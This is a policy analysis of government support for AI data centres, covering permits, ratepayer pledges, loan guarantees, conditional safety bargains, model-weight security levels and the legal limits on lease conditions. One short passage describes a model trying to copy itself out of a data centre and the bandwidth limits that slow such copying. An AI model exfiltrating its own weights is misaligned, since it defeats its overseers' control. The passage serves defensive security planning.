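Officials have also helped companies sell abroad. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the rapid build-out, lists chip sales that the administration brokered with other governments, a programme to promote exports of American AI technology, and a State Department "concierge" service for foreign buyers. These efforts are in tension with the aim of keeping AI infrastructure at home, since some of the exported chips will be used in data centres in other countries.

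### India and the United Kingdom

Other governments have chosen tools to suit their own bottlenecks. India offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income they earn from customers abroad through Indian data centres. The companies must serve Indian customers through a local reseller, so India keeps some tax on domestic business. Such a long promise protects companies from India demanding worse terms after they have invested, but it weakens India's later bargaining power.

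Britain's AI Growth Zones offer help with planning permission and grid connections in designated areas, along with cheaper electricity in some places that have power to spare, such as Scotland. This targets the right problem, because grid connections are Britain's main bottleneck. A zone can move a project up the grid connection queue, but it can't add transmission capacity.

### What Anthropic asked for

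*Build AI in America*, published in the same month as the permitting order, details what one developer, Anthropic, wanted. Anthropic forecast that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. If a handful of companies did the same, frontier training alone would need 20–25 gigawatts. A company that wanted a gigawatt-scale site running by 2028 would need its permits by 2026, because construction could take up to two years.

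Anthropic proposed leasing military and Department of Energy land for data centres, next to other federal land where builders could get power. It wanted one broad environmental review to cover many projects, and the Department of Energy to use its authority to partner on transmission lines, which would avoid long state reviews. If national security required it, the government could order utilities to connect a project. The company also asked for loans and guarantees for domestic makers of turbines and grid equipment, reserves of that equipment, and training for energy workers. It argued that the president could do all this without new authority from Congress.

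Several of these ideas, including federal land, broad reviews and new categorical exclusions, also appear in the July order. Other companies and some officials wanted the same things, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic caused the policy. The forecast remains unproven. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had only just passed one gigawatt in March 2026.

### The case for speed

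Supporters argue, first, that a country should want frontier models on its own soil, where police can protect a site against theft, courts can enforce orders, and a hostile government can't seize the chips. Anthropic warned that America might otherwise "offshore the requisite infrastructure" and the jobs with it. Security and legal control are good reasons to prefer Ohio to Abu Dhabi, but weaker reasons to prefer Ohio to Finland, because Finland is a NATO ally and American law already reaches American companies abroad to some extent. Hosting a model at home also gives officials the opportunity to inspect it, but they still need the legal authority to do so.

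Supporters also point out that private investors carry most of the risk. Brookfield, for example, plans to finance a $100 billion complex at Paducah. If demand for AI collapses, shareholders and lenders will take the first losses. A government that built the same capacity would bear those losses directly.

The most common argument for helping builders move faster is that delay helps China. Anthropic reported that China connected over 400 gigawatts of new power to its grid in a year, against several dozen in the United States, and that Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months. The gap in electricity generated is smaller than the gap in capacity, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. American export controls also limit China's supply of advanced chips, so more electricity doesn't automatically mean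 more AI computing. Still, if a lack of power limits American developers, long permit delays leave the country with less computing capacity than it could have had.

### A bargain about electricity bills

By early 2026 the administration had begun asking for something in return. On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Trump described the exchange to them in the White House's *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026): "We'll get you fast permits, and you'll build your own plants." He also promised approvals within weeks, although states issue most of the permits a power plant needs.

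The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments, and nothing in its text concerns AI models. The companies will build, bring or buy new power for their data centres and pay its full cost. They will pay for the grid upgrades the sites require. They will negotiate separate electricity rates and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them, even if they don't use the electricity. They will hire and train local workers. They will also coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available in an emergency.

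The promise to pay for unused power matters most if the AI boom ends badly. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for a data centre and the operator leaves after three years. Without that promise, the utility would try to recover the remaining cost from its other customers.

But the pledge isn't legally binding. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports that it has no enforcement mechanism and that the White House announced no independent audits, penalties or method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. Mondaq's legal commentary *White House's "BYOG" Policy Creates Opportunities* adds that the pledge doesn't specify how long the commitments last. The president proclaimed the commitments national policy, but this created no penalty for breaking them.

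Some of the commitments also cost the companies little, because builders already wanted their own power plants to avoid waiting for the grid. Trump told the executives that they couldn't build without this arrangement. The promise to pay for grid upgrades and unused power is more demanding. OpenAI repeated much the same promise about its power and grid costs in November 2026, which suggests that signing in March hadn't settled the matter.

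Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy-market experts doubted the pledge would protect consumers. A company that pays all its own bills can still raise other people's if it buys gas and turbines that utilities also need, or pushes up prices in a regional electricity market before new plants open.

In July the White House announced more than 200 new signatories to its consumer-protection pledge, including 23 governors, over 150 electricity sellers and 29 data-centre developers. MeriTalk's *White House Expands Pledge to Protect Consumers From AI Data Center Growth* reports two examples the administration cites as evidence that the policy works: Southern Company is freezing base rates in Georgia through 2029, and Meta is paying the whole cost of connecting its data centre in Louisiana. Neither example shows what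 would have happened without the pledge, and connection is only part of the cost of supplying a data centre. Signing up governors and utilities could matter more in the long run, since utilities propose electricity rates and state regulators approve them.

### The bill that Congress didn't pass

House Republicans tried to give the idea some legal backing with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed the House 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026. State regulators would have to consider making users of 100 megawatts or more at one site pay the full extra cost of the power plants and grid upgrades built for them. The proposed standard would also have utilities require financial assurance from these users before starting the work, according to Townhall's *Senate Democrats Block Ratepayer Protection Act Aimed at Shielding Families* (2026). This assurance would protect other customers better than a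 promise from a company that may later go bankrupt.

The act only requires states to consider the standard, so a state could hold its hearings, reject the standard and still comply. The day after the House vote, Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote. He offered his own bill, the GRID Savings Act, which would require large data centres to pay, but a Republican blocked it.

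On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance the House bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. Only four Democrats supported it. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* quotes the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, calling the bill "totally optional". Republicans accused Democrats of blocking relief for households shortly before an election. Both sides were partly right, because the bill required little but would have put the question before regulators in states that had avoided it.

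Without waiting for Congress, California's governor signed seven data-centre bills on 21 September, three of which shift grid costs from households to operators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The House bill's prospects remained uncertain in late November. Barragán, a Democrat who voted for it as "a first step", wants to add annual environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. These disputes are about household bills, pollution and water, the issues that voters near a data centre notice. The companies' voluntary safety promises, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, were made separately from any permit.

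### Would companies have built anyway?

Studies of business incentives in general suggest that most companies would have made the same decision without them. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical state and local incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them. However, Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data centre investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

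These findings can be reconciled. Data centres spend far more on taxable equipment than most businesses do, and many states exempt it, so a state that charges full sales tax stands out as expensive. But an investment that Virginia loses may go to Ohio instead. The auditors looked at what Virginia gained, so their figure is little help in judging whether tax breaks increase total computing in the country.

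The Carnegie model suggests that tax incentives have little effect on how much gets built nationally. Ending state tax incentives would lower a project's value by about 3 percent, and ending the federal deduction for equipment would lower it by 0.6 percent. A hyperscaler would almost certainly still build without them. But the federal deduction may matter more than the model implies to companies short of cash, which now include some of the largest, because it postpones tax they would otherwise owe in the years when they buy the most chips.

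The public cost can be high relative to the number of jobs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts 8,000 construction jobs and about 600 permanent jobs at Paducah. Brookfield expects about 70 percent of the $100 billion to go to computing equipment. If a state exempted $70 billion of equipment from a 6 percent sales tax, it would forgo $4.2 billion, or $7 million for each permanent job. The state loses that revenue only if the project would have come without the exemption, and local governments might recover part of it through property tax. Property tax revenue is less certain on federal land, which AI Now notes is exempt from state and local taxes unless Congress arranges a payment in their place.

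There is stronger evidence that faster approval would get more built, since in the same model a year's delay costs a project more than losing both tax breaks. But the federal government doesn't control most of the delays that matter, so it may find it easier to give companies money than to speed up their projects.

### A federal guarantee

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After immediate criticism online, she said that American strength in technology required "the private sector and government playing their part", according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal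 bailout.

Loan guarantees appeal to governments because they need no cash upfront. Lenders charge less because the Treasury will repay them if the borrower can't. Chips make poor security for a loan because they lose value quickly. Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan for chips and the borrower fails with $8 billion still owed. If the used chips sell for $3 billion, taxpayers lose $5 billion. If the company succeeds, its shareholders keep the profit.

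Friar's idea was less new than the reaction implied. Four months earlier, the permitting order had directed the Commerce Department to launch financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loan guarantees. Later that November, the government backed a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that will supply Microsoft. AI Now counts this loan as part of a bailout that it says has already begun. That word is hard to justify here, because AI Now's own definition requires support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was not at risk of collapse. The loan is also tiny compared with what the hyperscalers spend. But it shows the government using public credit for power supply, which can expose taxpayers to some of the risk of the AI boom without a loan to an AI company.

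Brookings compares federal support for AI to federal support for the American railways. From 1862 the government gave railway companies land and 30-year loans, and the companies borrowed more from private investors against the same assets. Washington secured low rates for its own freight, but farmers in towns with a single line had no such protection. Shipping goods a short distance from one of those towns could cost twice as much per unit of weight as shipping them farther on a route with competition. Congress created a regulator in 1887, after decades of complaints. The comparison has limits, because AI developers compete with one another much more than those railways did, but it is a useful warning about timing. The government had the most bargaining power when it was handing out the land, and it used that power mostly to get a discount for itself.

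For now, private companies carry most of the direct risk. Even at Portsmouth, where the project is on federal land, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover part of the potential losses. The greater danger to taxpayers may be a bailout that the government never promised. AI investment is now large enough to affect national growth, so a government facing a wave of failures could decide that a bailout would cost less than letting the companies fail. AI Now wants Congress to declare in advance that it won't rescue AI companies, but a later Congress could ignore that declaration.

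### Powers kept and powers spent

Embracing private builders leaves most of the government's legal powers over AI models intact. Congress can still require safety tests, set security standards or create a right to inspect data centres, and it can apply those rules to existing sites. The Commerce Department still licenses chip exports, and federal agencies can still refuse to buy a model. A future president could easily revoke Trump's permitting order, which itself revoked an order that President Biden had signed six months earlier.

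Federal efforts to help private builders may weaken the states. The administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws, and AI Now points out that it has planned to include permitting in its proposals. If Congress agreed, all states would lose powers they now hold, including those that welcome data centres.

A government that embraces private builders gives up its power to refuse a project each time it issues a permit or leases out land. When it skips a review, it also gives up a chance to learn about the project. The US federal government is trying to learn more by other means. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, its energy statistics agency, began three voluntary surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington State and the area around Northern Virginia. Data Center Frontier reports that the surveys cover electricity use, cooling and servers. The answers will help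 grid planners, but they won't include which models the servers train or how well the operator protects them.

The government can still negotiate terms for some federal land. Its selection of Amentum for Savannah River was not a final lease, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, and the project still needed safety and security reviews. The government could add a right of inspection to the lease before signing it. Amentum would then have to pass the obligation on to whichever developer rents the computing power.

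## Conditional support: trading permits, land and power for safety commitments

The government could seek more than a right of inspection at Savannah River. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy negotiating what it calls a phased lease (NNSA 2026), could also ask who will rent the chips, how the operator will guard them, and whether outsiders may test the models that run on them.

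Under conditional support, a government offers permits, land and power in exchange for safety commitments. Such an agreement can easily sound strict while giving the government almost nothing it can enforce.

### The parts of an agreement

Suppose a government offers a data-centre operator a large site and quick permits, and the operator plans to rent the capacity to a frontier developer.

| Part | A version that could work | A version that would probably fail |
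|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Land and power that arrive in stages, as the company meets its obligations | Every permit on the first day, or a fast review that rivals get without conditions |
| Obligation | Specific measures, such as two authorised people for any access to a model's weights | A promise to follow best practice in AI safety |
| Who it binds | The operator and each frontier developer that rents there, with guarantees from their parent companies | Only the company that applied for the permit |
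| Checking | Inspectors whom the government chooses, with a right to enter and see records | A yearly letter in which the company declares that it has complied |
| Penalty | Fixed sums from a deposit, then loss of later phases, then termination | Closure of the whole site as the only sanction |
| Duration | As long as frontier models run there, with scheduled updates to the technical standard | Until opening day, or for decades under a standard from 2026 |

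A faster permit is the hardest benefit to take back. A company can repay a grant, but it cannot give back the six months it gained by opening a site early. A government that offers faster permits therefore needs other leverage. It could require a performance bond, a sum that the company puts up at the start and loses if it breaks the agreement. By Carnegie's figures, opening a 100-megawatt site six months early is worth about $353 million, which gives a rough upper limit for the bond. The government could also withhold power for the second building until the first passes an inspection.

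The penalty has to allow for the chance that a breach goes undetected. Suppose a developer would save $50 million by skipping a security measure, and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching it. A fine of $100 million has an expected cost of only $25 million, so skipping the measure still saves money. To deter this, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. Closing the site would cost the company at least that much, but officials would hesitate to do it because it would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. They are more likely to use a smaller penalty that they can collect without a long court case.

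A contract generally binds only its parties, so it matters who has signed. At Portsmouth, SB Energy controls the site and OpenAI rents the capacity. If OpenAI promised the government that outsiders could inspect its computers, SB Energy would have no duty to let them onto the site. Nor would OpenAI have a duty to provide its models for testing if only SB Energy had promised that every model would be tested.

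A workable agreement binds both the operator and the developer. The operator agrees to admit inspectors, to rent frontier-scale capacity only to developers that have signed their own agreements with the government, and to suspend any tenant that breaks the terms of its agreement. The developer accepts the possibility of suspension in its rental contract, so the operator doesn't face a lawsuit for obeying the government. Later tenants have to sign the same terms before they move in.

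Buildings last for decades, while attackers' methods and tests for AI models change within months, so a technical standard fixed in the agreement would soon be useless. But a company that agrees to follow whatever standard the government later chooses exposes itself to the hold-up problem, in which the government can raise its demands once the company has already built. The agreement can address both problems by letting a named technical body update the standard on a schedule, with a limit on how much the changes may cost in any year.

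### The Biden order

The United States came closest to this kind of bargain with Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find at least three sites each, if possible, for frontier data centres. The departments were to hold a competition and announce the winners by 30 June 2025. Winners would lease the land, own what they built there, and get priority for federal permits. The target for full operation was the end of 2027.

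Applicants had to describe the training they planned to run at the site and their proposed security measures. Officials would then weigh at least 16 criteria, from finance and construction experience to labour standards and the effect on competition. The departments also had to include ten terms in the leases, as far as their legal powers allowed.

The power term required a tenant to obtain enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour, from plants that could deliver to it. This is much harder than matching over a whole year, which lets a company count surplus solar power from a June afternoon against electricity it uses on a December night. The definition of clean power included nuclear plants, and gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon.

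Tenants would also pay all the costs, including environmental reviews, transmission lines, the eventual removal of the data centre, and rent at market value. The government was offering a site and a faster start, with almost no subsidy, so the order would achieve nothing if it failed to speed up projects.

Tenants had to follow government standards for the cyber, physical and supply-chain security of the equipment at the site and the weights of any model there. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing AI models, would choose the standards. Within a year, the Defense Department had to issue stricter rules, with penalties, for protecting the hardware, and the Energy Department had to apply much the same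 rules to its own sites.

The condition on models was weaker. Owners and operators had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models that developers trained, ran or stored at the site. The condition set no standard for the models to meet and gave the institute no power to delay a release. It also applied to the data centre's owner and operator, while the order expressly allowed a third party to do the training, so an operator could have signed in good faith and had no model to offer for testing.

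Other terms required tenants to disclose their investors, offer their models to the government for national-security work, plan to rent spare capacity to small firms, and explore further clean energy. Developers that owned and operated their data centres had to buy an appropriate share of American-made chips or plan how to start using them.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 with one sentence in his permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The replacement still offers federal land but contains no terms on testing models or protecting their weights.

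Almost certainly, nobody had signed a lease under the Biden order before it was revoked. The day after the revocation, the Energy Department named four of its sites that were ready for it to invite private partners. Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that the department would solicit proposals in the coming months. The Biden timetable had called for winners three weeks earlier. The Defense Department was supposed to run the competition jointly with the Energy Department, so a lease on military land is unlikely too, though the evidence is weaker.

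The Biden administration set out its conditions in an order issued in its last week, too late to include them in any contract. A signed lease would probably have outlasted the order, because a president can cancel an instruction to officials much more easily than a contract with a company.

### Special Compute Zones

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a more ambitious trade in the final part of its series *Compute in America*. The government would create Special Compute Zones where companies could quickly build training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. Suitable sites included federal land, retiring coal plants, sites near existing nuclear plants, and areas with good geothermal prospects. In return, developers and operators would have to protect their technology against the most sophisticated attackers.

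The case for conditional support rests on a market failure. A developer doesn't bear all the harm that a stolen model can do to the public, so it would spend too little on security even without competitors. Competition makes this worse. Suppose that protection against Chinese state hackers delays a developer by four months. If all its rivals accept the same delay, their relative positions don't change, but a developer that goes first falls four months behind. Now suppose the government offers electricity six months early to any company that accepts the security requirements. That company ends up two months ahead of a rival that declines the offer, so competition gives developers a reason to improve security.

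IFP's figures support Carnegie's finding that speed is a better incentive than cheap electricity. IFP calculated that the capital cost of a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips, spread over four years, was about $11,250 per chip per year, compared with roughly $552 for electricity. Halving the price of electricity would therefore save the operator the equivalent of only about 2.5 percent of the capital cost.

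IFP wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One part of the act could give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. Another allows loans, which could carry security requirements. IFP cited earlier federal programmes that tied electricity grid funding to cybersecurity plans, and the CHIPS Act's terms for semiconductor subsidies. It also argued that the lending power might let agencies shorten or waive environmental review, though it conceded that projects under the act had so far undergone such reviews.

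It criticized the Biden order on three grounds. The order opened federal land without a full plan to speed up permits there or relieve shortages of equipment such as gas turbines. Its clean-power rule ignored how much new capacity would have to run on gas in the near term. Its security requirements were too weak to stop a determined foreign government.

Trump's order answered the second criticism and partly answered the first. It did not address the third, and it abandoned the idea of trading government support for safety commitments. IFP's criticism of the clean-power rule was reasonable, but using gas did not guarantee speed either. IFP itself noted that the largest turbine maker had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

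IFP listed existing federal security standards that companies should meet, including the strictest levels for defence contractors and for government cloud services, but acknowledged that meeting all of them would not be enough. It therefore wanted intelligence agencies to warn operators about threats, screen staff, track equipment shipments, and stage attacks on the data centres to find weaknesses. Companies can't buy most of this help and no American state can provide it, so it is a useful thing for the federal government to offer in return for safety commitments, even where permits are already fast.

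The proposal covers theft but not most other dangers. A developer could meet every security term and then release a model that helps its users commit serious crimes.

### Security levels and their cost

Most discussions of how much security to ask for use a scale introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to withstand.

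| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. This estimate is an informed guess, because companies don't publish this information.

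The most detailed account of SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. It describes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with expertise well ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force has in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research.

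Their draft would cut the developer's working network off from the internet. Within that network, the most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where computers run only approved code and very little data can flow out. The limit on outgoing data helps prevent theft because frontier weights are so large. They fill terabytes, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, so nobody can memorise them and they are hard to smuggle out over a network. A one-terabyte file would take about three months to copy over a connection of one megabit per second.

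The buildings would follow American rules for handling top-secret intelligence, including shielding against the faint signals that electronics give off. Nobody would enter a protected area alone. The chips would keep a model encrypted until it was inside the processor and would resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this standard, and new security features take years to develop.

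These requirements address timing better than cost. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It warns that companies can't add the slow parts, such as buildings and chips, at short notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. If a government requires SL5 only after a data centre is running, the owner may have to rebuild it.

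Neither SL4 nor SL5 has an established price, but it is easier to estimate how much a company would be willing to pay for them. If opening a one-gigawatt site six months sooner is worth about $3.5 billion, and the site with its chips costs $30–50 billion, security could add at least 7 percent to the cost before it cancelled out the gain. If the extra construction delayed opening by three months, the company could spend only about half as much on security.

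Complying with the draft may also burden developers more by slowing their work than by adding expenses such as thicker walls, especially if they are racing competitors. Developers would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several campuses. Researchers used to trying new software every day would have to wait for approval.

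Data centres that only run finished models are easier to secure than those that train them, because less has to go in and out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders can already protect such sites against advanced state attackers with proven technology, including hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A government could therefore require this protection now at data centres that run models for its own security agencies. For training sites, it could use the task force's idea and require a building that the developer can bring up to SL5 within six months. The company would pay for shielding and secure rooms early, but adopt slower working methods only when its models became dangerous enough to justify them.

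Any such requirement needs a standard that an inspector can apply. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value that foreign states and skilled insiders will try to steal it. In July 2026 NIST published a draft guide to securing AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, says the guide may eventually shape federal purchasing rules. The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop also lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft. The SL3 standard is likely to be useful first, because most developers are already close to meeting it.

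### Conditions on the site and on the model

Security and power conditions apply to a site. Officials can write them into a lease, inspectors can check them, and they stay in place when the tenant changes. Conditions on a model concern the developer's conduct and might require the developer to let outsiders test the model before release, report serious incidents, or stop training when a test reveals a specified danger.

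A model is hard to tie to one building because it is a file that can be moved. A developer may train it on one campus, refine it on another and serve users from dozens more. If only one campus has a testing condition, the developer can do its riskiest work elsewhere. The Biden order covered models that were at the site at some point, so a company could have avoided the evaluations by keeping its most capable model off the site.

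The operator is also badly placed to certify that its tenants' models are safe, because it rents out computers and usually has no right to look at what its tenants are training. Better security makes checking even harder. Under the SL5 draft, even someone who controls the surrounding computers shouldn't be able to read the model.

A stopping rule also requires somebody to interpret ambiguous test results, decide within days whether they meet the rule's threshold, and order a halt that could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a month. An agency that leases land doesn't have the staff for that. Incident reports are much easier to require because nobody has to agree in advance on what would justify a halt. The operator can report break-ins, and the developer can report dangerous behaviour by its models.

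The best way around the problem is to bind the developer for all of its models in exchange for the use of one site. While it rented capacity there, the developer would let government testers examine every model above a stated capability before release, wherever it had trained the model. Access to the site would only be the developer's reason to sign, so it has to be valuable enough to justify accepting a rule for the whole business. But a developer that had already accepted the rule at one site would give up almost nothing more by accepting it at a second.

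The two kinds of condition overlap when a model tries to copy itself out of the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat, and expect most defences against foreign spies to help against it too. For example, a low-bandwidth outgoing connection slows the copying whether a spy or the model is doing it. Their first draft doesn't yet include measures designed for such a model.

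### Conditions for public benefit

In *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, the AI Now Institute proposes conditions on existing federal support, including tax breaks, loans and faster permits. It does not want the conditions used to justify new support. Data centres would have to run on renewable power at all hours and pay the full cost of serving them. Their owners would give up state and local tax breaks, and no executive at the companies involved could earn more than $5 million a year until Congress had passed comprehensive protections. None of the conditions concerns model testing or the theft of weights.

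The enforcement terms are stronger than those in the Biden order. A company that broke a condition would automatically repay support in proportion to the breach, and repeated breaches would end it. Officials would check claims against independent records, such as payroll data for promised jobs and audited utility bills for grid costs. Limits and penalties would apply to the parent company and all its affiliates together, so a developer couldn't escape them by setting up a new subsidiary for each site. A safety agreement could use these terms with little change.

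The obligations are less practical as a trade. In the Carnegie model, the immediate tax deduction for equipment is worth about $61 million to a 100-megawatt site. A company would give up the deduction rather than do without gas and nuclear power, and the government would then get neither the renewable energy nor the right to inspect. AI Now may accept that outcome, because it would rather see fewer data centres. A government that wants companies to accept the commitments has to make sure they cost less than the benefit is worth.

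AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends a ban on data centres on federal land. If they are allowed, it recommends requiring public ownership and limiting the sites to public research, which would exclude defence industry work, among other uses. These conditions are closer to public computing than to a bargain with a private builder.

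In their Carnegie study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a much lighter approach, in which governments would fast-track the review of projects that met published criteria, such as clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments. They advise against spending public money on such a profitable industry. Using published criteria is quicker than negotiating each project separately and leaves less room for favouritism. But a company gets the whole benefit of a fast track before its data centre opens, so the approach suits conditions that can be met in advance, such as paying for a substation. Governments would need a bond or a later permit to enforce continuing duties.

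### What American law allows

An agency can impose only conditions that its statute permits. A state official who issues an air permit can limit a turbine's pollution, but has no authority to demand tests of the AI model that will be trained using the turbine's electricity. A legislature would have to grant that authority first.

The Constitution also limits what governments can demand in exchange for a land-use permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if the couple allowed the public to walk across their property. The Supreme Court held that such a demand must serve the same purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) it added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects, and in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013)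 it extended both rules to demands for money. A county can therefore charge a data centre's developer for the road and water main the project needs, but it would probably lose in court if it charged the developer for a national AI testing laboratory.

These rules protect property, so they may not apply to a developer's promise to test its models. They could apply to a right of entry for inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the court ruled against a California regulation that gave union organisers access to farms, but said that governments can generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. Inspections of physical security seem easier to defend on this basis than a general right to examine a tenant's research.

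Conditions on a model's output would raise free-speech objections. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said elsewhere. A developer might make the same argument against a lease that restricted the output of all its models. It would have a harder time objecting to a lease that required locks, staff screening or a report after a break-in.

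The federal government has the most freedom on its own land. As the AI Now Institute notes, the Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress broad power over that land, and Congress could even require data centres there to follow local approval rules. Officials acting without Congress must follow existing leasing laws. The security and cost terms in the Biden order address a landlord's normal concerns, but a rule covering models the tenant trained elsewhere would be easier to defend legally if Congress authorised it.

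### Why companies might refuse

A bargain can fail because it has too many conditions, even if each one is reasonable, since each reduces what the company gains from the deal. A clean-power rule that delayed opening by three months would remove half the value of a six-month head start, before the company had spent anything on security. The Biden order also added conditions on American chips, labour standards and access for small firms. Its supporters could answer that public backing for data centres depends on clean power and good jobs, and the later backlash over electricity bills partly supports them.

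A state can pursue some of these aims through general laws, such as rules on electricity rates or pollution that apply to every data centre, including those already running. But shielding is expensive to add to a finished building, so the conditions that belong in the first agreement are those that would be expensive to add later, along with the inspection rights needed to enforce them.

Strict conditions may also favour the largest companies, which can spread the cost of a security department over many sites. IFP's zones would start at 5 gigawatts, a size that only a few companies could use. Those companies also have some influence over the standards. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, though contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Their knowledge is hard to replace, but they have an interest in rules that they can meet and newcomers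 can't. The Biden order tried to limit the problem by asking for at least one winning bid from a group of smaller organisations, if a qualified one applied. Officials could also reserve the costly duties for developers whose models are dangerous enough to need them, so that a start-up renting a few hundred chips to analyse medical scans wouldn't have to meet SL5.

Companies that don't want to accept safety conditions can build elsewhere. IFP feared that they would go to the Gulf, though American export licences make that option less secure than it looks. They could also stay in the US and build on private land in a state like Texas, with their own gas plant and no safety terms. A moratorium would prevent this by stopping everyone from building, but it would cause much more delay. Conditional support leaves the option open, so the government has to offer companies something they can't get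 on private land.

Since July 2025 the federal government has offered faster permits to any project that is large enough, which makes it harder to trade permits for safety commitments. A company has no reason to accept security duties in return for a review it can already get. The government would have to scale back the faster reviews or find something else to trade. It can still offer federal sites without a signed lease and, unlike any other landlord, help from intelligence agencies.

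## How well conditions and voluntary promises have held

No company has publicly accepted a safety agreement of this kind for a data centre, so evidence on whether such terms last has to come from similar bargains. The closest is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, through which the US government pays companies to build semiconductor factories. The US also licenses exports of advanced chips to the Gulf in exchange for security commitments. AI developers have made promises to governments since 2023, but they received nothing in return that officials could later take away.

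### Paying for factories by milestone

Congress provided $39 billion to build or expand chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department signs a contract with each company and pays out grants only after the company proves it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Because the company spends its own money first, officials keep some bargaining power throughout construction.

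The contracts set three kinds of date, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A company can miss a milestone's anticipated date without penalty, but if it misses the later due date, it loses the payment attached to that milestone. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the project's clawback date, the department may demand back money it has already paid.

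By April 2026 the companies had met every required milestone by its due date, though some were behind their anticipated schedules. The department had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of the grants it had awarded. This is a good record, but the department was paying companies to finish factories they wanted and planned to sell products from, whereas safety duties usually cost a developer money and earn it little.

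Other terms dealt with profits and China. GAO reported in December 2025 that the department had negotiated profit-sharing terms for 27 of the first 40 projects. If profits rise above an agreed threshold, the company pays part of them to the government, so a company that exaggerated its need for help has to return some of the gain.

The act itself bars a company from materially expanding its production of advanced chips in China or a few other countries for ten years after an award. The department's rules set the limit at a 5 percent increase in a plant's capacity, or 10 percent for older types of chip. The department can recover the whole award from a company that exceeds the limit. These restrictions are more like a safety condition than the milestones are, because they limit something that a company might profitably do elsewhere.

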